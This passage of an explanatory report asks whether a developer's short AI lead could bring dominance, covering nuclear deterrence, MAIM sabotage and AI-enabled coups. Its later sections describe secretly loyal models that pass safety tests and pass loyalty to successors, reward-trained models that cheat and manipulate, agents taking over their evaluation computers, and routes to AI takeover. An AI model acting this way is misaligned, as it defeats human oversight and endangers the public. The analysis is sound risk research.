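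Competition also limits how much the leader can reinvest. The economist Jason Furman has called the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive", and Noahpinion grants that fast followers could still drive down profits if progress slowed. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI cut its prices in October 2026, at about the time Google took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Lower prices may bring in more customers, but those customers keep more of the benefit, and the developer has less profit from each sale to spend on compute.

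The industry may still end up with very few suppliers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) explains that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, since companies that train large models for the same tasks duplicate one another's costs. But it adds that being first does not always protect a company. When the market grows quickly and the technology changes slowly, the first company keeps its advantage only if it invests heavily in products, marketing and distribution. A few companies that take turns in the lead could together hold great power over their customers without any of them steadily pulling ahead of the others, as the leader does in RAND's model.

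## Could a developer's lead overcome a nuclear-armed state?

A lead of a few weeks would probably not let anyone overpower a nuclear-armed state. The leader would have to prevent almost all retaliation, and most specialists on deterrence doubt that even very capable AI could guarantee that. Much of the equipment needed would also take years to build. But a government that feared the leader would soon be able to overpower it might attack first, even if that fear was mistaken.

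Wealth alone would not be enough to overcome a nuclear-armed state. RAND's threshold for extreme economic dominance was a hundredfold gap in income. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together already have about a thousandfold advantage over North Korea, yet have little ability to make it give way on issues it cares about. This is partly because North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, but nuclear weapons make an attack far riskier.

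### What the leader would have to achieve

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. On the same podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways to take it away. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to make the retaliation harmless.

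Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military capability extremely rapidly. If the improvement were gradual, other states could start their own projects and keep up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

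minimum prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's loss from the attack itself. In the table, D is 100 and I is 1.

| Chance of disarming the victim | Smallest prize that justifies the strike |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

Even with a 50 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have to value winning more than avoiding nuclear retaliation. AI that raised the chance of success from almost nothing to 50 per cent would therefore do little to make an attack worthwhile. An improvement from 90 to 99 per cent would be more dangerous, because it would cut the gain needed to justify an attack to a sixth.

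How much retaliation a government would accept is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. A second school, which has long shaped American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A leader who agreed with that school might act on a less complete advantage.

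A company also owns no nuclear missiles. A splendid first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, so the developer's own government would have to supply them and order the attack. The realistic question is therefore whether one state could disarm another with the leading developer's help.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear-armed submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI would most plausibly help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites with patrols by underwater drones.

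Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that by the mid-2030s large groups of satellites could pick up traces of submarines, and underwater drones could follow them. He argues that cost has been the main obstacle, and that AI could remove it by automating the design and engineering work.

Researchers who have studied submarine detection are mostly more doubtful. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar offered a real but modest improvement. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick (2025) expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked 30 years ahead and judged that submarines' advantages were likely to disappear.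 Both forecasts could be right, since they cover different periods. A superintelligence might shorten either period, although seawater would still absorb radio waves.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it was never good enough to enable a first strike that would have prevented nuclear retaliation. Russian and Chinese submarines now generally stay closer to home, where their own navies can protect them, and defenders can confuse a search with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

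Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Faster analysis could greatly reduce the area an attacker must search and bombard. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned that technology was making the United States and others increasingly able to attack such weapons.

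However, *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, found that low-cost countermeasures can defeat tracking by space-based radar, and concluded that such radar was unlikely to endanger mobile missiles enough to upset the nuclear balance. A state can cover stretches of road with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, so a state that is behind in AI could still protect its launchers.

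### Stopping the missiles that survive

The better an attacker's missile defence, the less complete its first strike has to be. If a state has 600 warheads, a strike that destroys 98 per cent of them leaves 12, and a defence that stops three-quarters of those lets three through on average. Without the strike, the same defence would let 150 through. These averages are misleading if the surviving warheads are together, as they would be on a submarine, which can carry up to 200.

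Land-based missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China arrive in less than half an hour. In that time, a defence has to detect perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, tell real warheads from decoys, and hit them. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help predict trajectories and recognise decoys, but the defender would need reliable training data, which rivals could spoil by manipulating their missile tests.

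Pimpale expects AI to change the economics of missile defence. In his example, the defender loses when a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but could win if the interceptor cost only $100,000. That would take a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

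Even a tenfold fall in costs may be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues that production would also become cheaper, because engineering and testing make up much of the price of specialised parts. He also assumes that the follower's costs don't fall, but a follower with similar AI a few months later would get cheaper missiles and decoys too.

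A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles.

### Command systems and new kinds of weapon

A lead in AI might matter soonest in hacking, since it requires no new factories. A nuclear power depends on satellites, radars, command posts and radio links to detect an attack and order a response. The American network includes more than 150 systems. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on such networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. He thinks a cyberattack might delay a response long enough to help an attacker destroy submarines and launchers, but that it could not replace the physical attacks needed to destroy them.

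Nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world. They use different software and frequencies, and some parts may not be digital at all. An intruder would need to stay inside for a long time, and a state that discovered the intrusion might treat it as the start of a nuclear attack. Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

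A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it. A cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure is an example of the first, and a reliable missile shield would be an example of the second. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage from superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

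One of these possible weapons might help the weaker side more than the stronger one. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", AI that hides a state's intentions and capabilities behind elaborate deceptions. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, uses the same phrase, but he sees such a machine as a reason to expect deterrence to survive. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI may improve deception more than detection. To protect 20 launchers, a state would then only have to create enough doubt about where they were.

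### From a breakthrough to a usable weapon

Whether a lead is long enough depends on how fast the leader can turn it into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state can adapt. Satellites, interceptors and fleets of underwater drones take years to build, and other governments can watch the construction. The leader could improve its analysis of existing intelligence much sooner, and rivals might not notice. Winter-Levy therefore expects a very fast takeoff to open dangerous "windows of vulnerability", during which one state could find another's weapons before their owner knew to hide them better.

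Testing would take up much of such a window. Nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine and launcher of a nuclear power, and trying out malware on its command network could start a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations, which are only as good as its knowledge of the target. A president would then have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI system reported that it had found everything. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept such a report without question. A government that had trusted superhuman AI for years might accept the report more easily than one that had first used such AI seven weeks earlier.

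### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That lead lasted about 30 times as long as a typical model now holds first place on Epoch AI's index, but it didn't give the United States control of the Soviet Union. During those four years, communist governments took power across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

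One reason was that the United States had very few bombs. Its stockpile held nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. Few bombers could carry them, and most Soviet targets were out of range without bases abroad. In May 1949, an American military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the country surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

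American leaders also had political reasons for restraint. According to Winter-Levy, they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. They may also have felt little urgency, because in July 1949 American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a technical breakthrough can take years to become a large, usable force. The American stockpile more than tripled between mid-1948 and mid-1949, so the monopoly ended just as the arsenal was becoming formidable. A superintelligence might shorten that delay, and a leader with fewer scruples might use a smaller advantage. But an attacker today would face an opponent that already has nuclear weapons, which the United States did not face during its monopoly.

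### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the Spanish conquest of Mexico. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Steel weapons, guns, horses and ships gave the Spaniards an advantage in battle.

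The Spaniards could not have taken Tenochtitlan with those advantages alone. In 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed hundreds. Cortés returned with fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. Smallpox had meanwhile killed the new Aztec ruler, Cuitlahuac, and a large share of the city's people, who had no immunity.

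The Spanish conquest of Peru followed a similar pattern. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, probably killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Francisco Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, and peoples who resented Inca rule joined him afterwards. But an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

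A small force with better technology can therefore defeat an empire if it finds powerful allies and its enemy is already in crisis. A developer might find such allies in a government, an army or a group of states that hoped to share in the victory, but it could not count on an epidemic that mostly spared its own side. The Aztecs also had no way to strike Spain, whereas a nuclear-armed state could destroy the developer's data centres and its country's cities within an hour.

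### Attacking before the leader is ready

If governments believe that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence, they have a reason to stop a rival from building it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to build it could avoid this danger only if its adversaries did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the adversaries thought they could win the race themselves. The first condition contradicts the usual case for racing, which assumes that rivals understand the stakes. The second is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. The third is most likely when the lead is short, but then the leader has little time to use whatever it builds.

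Katzke and Futerman think an adversary might limit its attack to hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and hope that the United States would not answer with all-out nuclear war. The United States seriously discussed a similar attack in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

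Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a stable system, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack after it happens, while MAIM is meant to disable a project before it succeeds.

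Their plan includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on the developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those sites.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies or insiders could still reach it. They expect covert action to make missile strikes unnecessary in most cases. To make the system safer, they recommend that states agree on the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a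 site that only serves ordinary customers.

### Objections to MAIM

The ladder ranks the attacks but does not specify the level of AI capability that would trigger each one. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from today's AI-assisted research, but developers will probably move gradually from one to the other. A state that sets the threshold low may attack a project that posed no threat, but if it sets the threshold high, the leader may already have the system that the attack was supposed to prevent. A sudden acceleration would make attacking too late more likely, since months of normal progress could happen in a few weeks.

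States may also be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which model runs inside it, and developers may use a new model internally for weeks before anyone outside learns of it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much progress comes from better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on large clusters in particular places. As those improve, developers may eventually be able to make progress without giant data centres. MAIM could therefore slow AI development for a time but probably not stop it permanently.

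The risk of escalation grows if the quieter methods fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. A well-defended project might use its own AI to repair flaws and detect spies, which would leave its rivals with few options besides missile strikes. A government could then bomb the wrong site if it misjudged where the dangerous model was. MAIM also works only if both sides already believe in it, because a government that sees its data centres as ordinary industry would regard an attack on them as unprovoked.

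The strength of the argument for MAIM also depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. If deterrence would survive, a rival's AI project threatens a nuclear power's existence less, and bombing the project would risk nuclear war to prevent a smaller harm. If it wouldn't, sabotage is easier to justify, but whoever is ahead also has more reason to continue in secret.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether. They think it might buy time to make AI safer, and they say they cannot tell whether it would carry a higher risk of nuclear escalation than an unrestrained race.

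### The case against racing

The usual reason for racing to build advanced AI is that the winner would dominate everyone else. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that the winner will not rule the world if the technology leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if it undermines deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever is ahead.

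Some of those risks would come from defensive measures. A state that feared for its arsenal might drive its launchers faster, build more warheads or let junior officers order a launch, all of which make accidents more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, so governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

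Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the assumptions behind racing are reasons not to race. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would give other states a reason to attack before it was finished. It would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, which is most likely when progress is as fast as a decisive advantage requires. Anyone who did control it would have enormous power in their own country. The argument applies only to people who already expect superintelligence to bring military dominance, so it does not depend on how likely that outcome is.

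*Against racing to AGI* questions that expectation. A very advanced system might defeat opponents with today's AI but not ones only slightly behind it. In the paper's example, a leader at capability level 30 might win only if its rivals were at level 15, not 29. The paper also cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance, since military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons. An intelligence explosion might create a large enough gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

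Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their argument as a game between two states. The table shows the value of each outcome to one state, first under the view they oppose and then after their revisions.

| What the state does | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrains | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the 4 because a race may not bring dominance, and the 2 because of the dangers when both sides race. It then says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised table, racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races.

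Their case therefore depends on restraint making the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing against a state that races. Under the revised numbers, restraint is the better choice only if it would lower that chance below 60 per cent. Under the original numbers, the chance would have to fall below about 27 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the ranking of the numbers matters, so these percentages are illustrations. They still think restraint would make the rival substantially less likely to race, because a state that races persuades its rivals that they have to race as well.

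## Who would hold the power: the developer's leaders, its government or the AI?

Whoever the AI systems obeyed would hold the power, and that might not be their legal owner. A chief executive could hold it if the systems secretly obeyed only them. A government could hold it by taking over the company, but power would still be concentrated, in the government instead of the company. If the systems obeyed nobody, the AI itself would hold the power.

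### Doing without other people

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to leave their barracks, officials have to carry out unlawful orders, and engineers have to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse, and that one person or a very small group could then stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

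The more helpers a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each helper has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 helpers, the plot has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret. With 20 helpers the chance is 82 per cent, and with five it is 95 per cent. The true figures would differ because real plotters choose people they trust, and people who are wavering watch what others do.

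In a December 2025 podcast interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar said that AI would also turn money into labour much faster. A billionaire who wants a larger workforce today has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations become hard to coordinate. AI workers need only compute, so some companies could become 10 or 100 times as large while others stayed the same size. Most people would meanwhile lose their main source of influence, because their ability to work would be worth little once machines did the same work. Strikes and refusals have force today because a government can lock someone up but can't confiscate that ability.

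### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three developments that would make such a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that openly takes orders from a single leader. American soldiers swear to defend the constitution, and a president who gives an unlawful order has to expect some of them to disobey, whereas a military robot might obey. Hadshar's example is a head of state who puts personally loyal AI into the armed forces and then cancels elections. This route suits people who already hold office, because they have the authority to replace staff. But it is slow and visible, so generals, legislators and manufacturers would have time to object.

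A developer's leaders are well placed to give its AI systems secret loyalties, because they control how the company trains its models. A secretly loyal system behaves normally and passes its safety tests until it has a chance to serve those leaders. If it helps to train its successors, it can pass the loyalty on. Customers would then install it themselves, in banks, ministries and weapons. It wouldn't have to run every weapon, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

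A few people could gain power through exclusive access to a powerful model, even if the model has no special loyalty to them and simply obeys its users. They would have better hacking, weapons design and strategic advice than anyone else. This risk depends most directly on the developer's lead, because it lasts only until outsiders have a comparable model. Before then, the insiders could also use the model to plant secret loyalties in other systems.

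### From a private conversation to control of a state

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a scenario that combines exclusive access with secret loyalties. It borrows the fictional company OpenBrain and the timetable from *AI 2027*. The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a developer that can't inspect an AI's goals will struggle to know whether it has instilled the right ones.

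| Date | What happens | Who could refuse or notice |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | The chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He discusses secret loyalties with an internal model that never refuses a request. | The model, if the company made it follow the same rules as its public models |
| August 2027 | On his orders, the model makes the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him. | Employees whom he asks for extra access, and the security and safety teams |
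| Rest of 2027 | A committee of officials and company representatives takes over major decisions. The company's best model passes its loyalty on to its successor. | Committee members, and researchers who test the successor |
| Early 2028 | The president gives the computing power of rival American projects to OpenBrain. | The president's officials, and rival executives, who demand an inspection |
| Late 2028 | The economy, the government and the armed forces adopt OpenBrain's AI. | Military engineers who check its code, journalists and voters |
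| Afterwards | A new president makes the chief executive an adviser. He replaces the other advisers and ends up making the real decisions. | The president, Congress and the public |

The plot is easiest to stop in August 2027, because the chief executive needs a few employees to give him access, and they can question his reasons without advanced AI. Most of the later checks depend on AI that is either loyal to him or too weak. The committee takes advice from his model, and when the rivals inspect the model's successor with their own weaker systems, they find nothing.

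A rival only a few weeks behind might have found the hidden loyalty, because at today's pace of progress its model would be almost as capable as the one it was inspecting. In the story, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead during an intelligence explosion. Even so, its chief executive needs well over a year to reach his final position, much longer than his lead. He stays ahead because the president shuts down his American rivals.

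Staff at the AI Futures Project estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, if AI itself does not take over. They think the chance is higher if small groups count too. The earlier Forethought estimate of about 8 per cent for routes that involve only a company's leader falls within that range, but both estimates are based on personal judgement.

The chief executive might not need to act in secret. Developers write documents that set out how their models should behave and whose instructions take priority. He could word such a document so that conflicts tended to be resolved in his favour, and employees who noticed might support him or feel unable to object. However, AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent a plot like this, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

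### The 2017 emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders worried about a takeover by one of their own long before any AI model could have helped with it. In 2017, they concluded that OpenAI would need billions of dollars for compute and should create a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk, then its co-chair, demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI wrote that account while Musk was suing it, but emails from the time show that two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, saw his demands in much the same way.

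In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Elon Musk that OpenAI's proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. ABC News describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as better-than-human AI. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces more of the message. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and argued that OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

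Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company on course for AGI would matter much more than any individual. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar argument about whole workforces. In 2017, the two could still block Musk's plan, probably because OpenAI could hardly manage without them. OpenAI rejected his terms that year, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

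The power struggle led to Sam Altman becoming chief executive, although Sutskever and Brockman had questioned him too in the same email. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them as saying that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

Dario Amodei expressed a similar worry in a television interview in November 2025, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. He warned that a small group of AI leaders, including him, should not be in charge of the technology's future, but this warning does not by itself limit his authority.

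In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo warned about a tiny group of people commanding superintelligences. A year earlier, he had told the podcast host Rodriguez that the number of separate AI minds might be just as small. If one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three models, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything, though his figures allow for anything from one to 15. Copies of the same model share the same values, so a million copies would not make a million independent decisions about whether to refuse an order.

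### What a government can do to a company

A government starts with far more power than any AI company. It can pass laws, withhold contracts, seize property, and send police or soldiers. Some of these powers work well only if officials understand what the company has built.

Legislators have to know which capabilities to regulate, and inspectors have to recognise a violation. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch a government unprepared. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. This difference helps to explain why so much of the expertise is inside companies.

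Officials may also learn of a breakthrough too late. Kokotajlo is not very worried when a company keeps a discovery secret today, since that company or another will probably sell a product based on it within six months. But he considers a six-month delay unacceptable if the company is hiding that it has fully automated AI research. Six months is almost four times as long as a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

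In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon used its power as a customer in a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to restrict the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive military contracts. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other American technology companies. At the time, the armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran.

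The designation threatened Anthropic's income and reputation, but it gave the Pentagon no control over Claude's weights or training. Carrying out such a threat also hurts the government more when its forces depend on the product. The Pentagon could turn to other American companies with models nearly as good. But if one developer were far ahead, the government would have to accept that developer's terms, settle for a weaker model or seize the company.

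The dispute also shows that a company can act as a check on the state. Anthropic limited what the armed forces could do with its AI, though the people who set those limits were not elected. Segal concludes that the United States has no predictable balance of power between AI companies and the government, and that who should govern AI remains an open question. In China, he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. A Chinese lead would therefore probably benefit the party's leaders more than a company's.

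Seizing a company gives officials legal control of its models, but they still need people who can run and inspect those models. A model's secret loyalty would survive the seizure because it is part of the weights. In AI Futures Project's story, OpenBrain's oversight committee arrives too late for this reason. Its members vote on the company's decisions, but the model is still loyal to the chief executive.

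Force requires less technical knowledge than the government's other options. Police can shut down a data centre without understanding the model inside, as long as they know where it is and are ordered to act in time. But shutting down a model does not let the government use it. Force could also fail if the police and the army relied on the developer's AI.

### If the government takes over

A government that takes control of the leading developer adds superintelligence to the army, police and tax system it already has. A chief executive would have to acquire those, usually against the state's resistance. The Forethought estimate assigns most of the total risk to heads of government partly for this reason.

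Technical leadership offers little protection against such a takeover. AI Futures Project cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government kept the bombs and later revoked his security clearance.

How concentrated the power becomes depends on who in the government can give the model orders. *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which the government partly nationalises AI and a committee that includes OpenBrain's chief executive ends up in control. The members can restrain one another, but AI Futures Project still considers it undesirable for one committee to hold so much power. Amadori and colleagues add that a state might not remain stable at home after winning the race.

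Citizens would also have less influence over a government that no longer needed their work or their taxes. Hadshar compares this with oil-rich autocracies, whose rulers get their revenue from oil and can neglect the public. A government that drew most of its income from AI companies could do the same.

### When the lead belongs to the AI

A developer benefits from its lead only if its best model does what the company wants. A misaligned model would have goals of its own, and most goals are easier to reach if nobody can switch the model off or retrain it, so it could seek control without hating people. During an intelligence explosion, such a model might write most of the company's research code, help to monitor other systems and train its own successor. It could use these roles to pursue its own goals while the company believed it still held the lead.

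An ambitious chief executive might make an AI takeover more likely. AI Futures Project points out that a takeover by a loyal AI and one by an AI exploiting its owner look basically identical from outside. The chief executive would have to trust an AI whose goals he couldn't inspect. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a human coup attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to rely on the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it.

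In three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that the danger of an AI takeover is close. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but he spoke for himself. He defines an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, much as humans do now. In that situation, a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military today.

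Developers train models by rewarding high scores, which he thinks produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A very capable model could ensure a high score by taking over the computers that award it, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking them back.

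El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports Christiano's view that an AI could take over its own company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, until humans were no longer in charge. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also said people might struggle to agree to shut the systems down, because AI could disrupt their efforts and anyone who stopped using it might fall behind those who continued.

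Christiano sees the attack on Hugging Face as an early part of this sequence, since the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their evaluation. But the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and showed no ambition to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said that such incidents had so far caused "very small-scale harms".

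He gave odds in the lectures and in a podcast interview that Zvi (2026) summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50 per cent |
| AI takeover within three years | "High risk", without a number |
| Loss of control within one year | Closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent |
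| Loss of control within one year if developers go at full speed | Significantly more than 10 per cent |
| Superintelligence within one year if development does not slow | About one in three |

Christiano cautioned that these numbers are subjective. Nobody has a model that produces them or similar past events to compare, and he said other people might put the risk at 10, 50 or 90 per cent. In the lecture, the coin flip applied only to the fastest and easiest path, but El Diario de Sonora presents it as his general estimate for the coming years. He hopes the real chance is much lower, though he considers the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

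The podcast figures are reasonably consistent. If the whole risk over the next year comes from superintelligence, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a risk of more than 10 per cent imply that humans lose control in at least 30 per cent of the cases in which it arrives. This consistency is weak evidence that the estimates are right, since they all come from one person.

Zvi finds Christiano's argument convincing but suspects that many people doubt the step from a local incident to a worldwide takeover. He says the process could stop if the AI got its reward and had no further goal, if it judged further action too risky, or if people noticed the problem while they could still reverse it. OpenAI regained control in the Hugging Face case, which supports the last possibility, but the systems involved were much weaker than the ones Christiano fears.

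### Why seeking dominance could defeat itself

The possibility of losing control is also an objection to seeking dominance. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first developer of superintelligence will overpower everyone else, from an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will probably lose control of it. Supporters of both largely agree on how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree on whether the people who operate a superintelligence can control it.

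A developer's leaders gain power only if their project wins a decisive advantage and its AI obeys them. The table uses invented numbers to compare two strategies.

| | Careful project | Hurried project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive advantage | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the AI then obeys | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the leaders rule | 32% | 30% |
| Chance that their own AI rules | 8% | 30% |

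Hurrying raises this project's chance of winning but not its leaders' chance of ruling, and it makes the project's own AI almost four times as likely to rule. With other numbers, hurrying could still help the leaders. For example, if the hurried project's AI obeyed 70 per cent of the time, their chance of ruling would rise to 42 per cent.

The objection is weaker when a rival would otherwise build an equally uncontrollable system, because one developer's restraint might then change only whose AI takes over. The objection is strongest when the leader could slow down without losing first place, but a lead of weeks leaves little time to do so.

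### People who could still refuse

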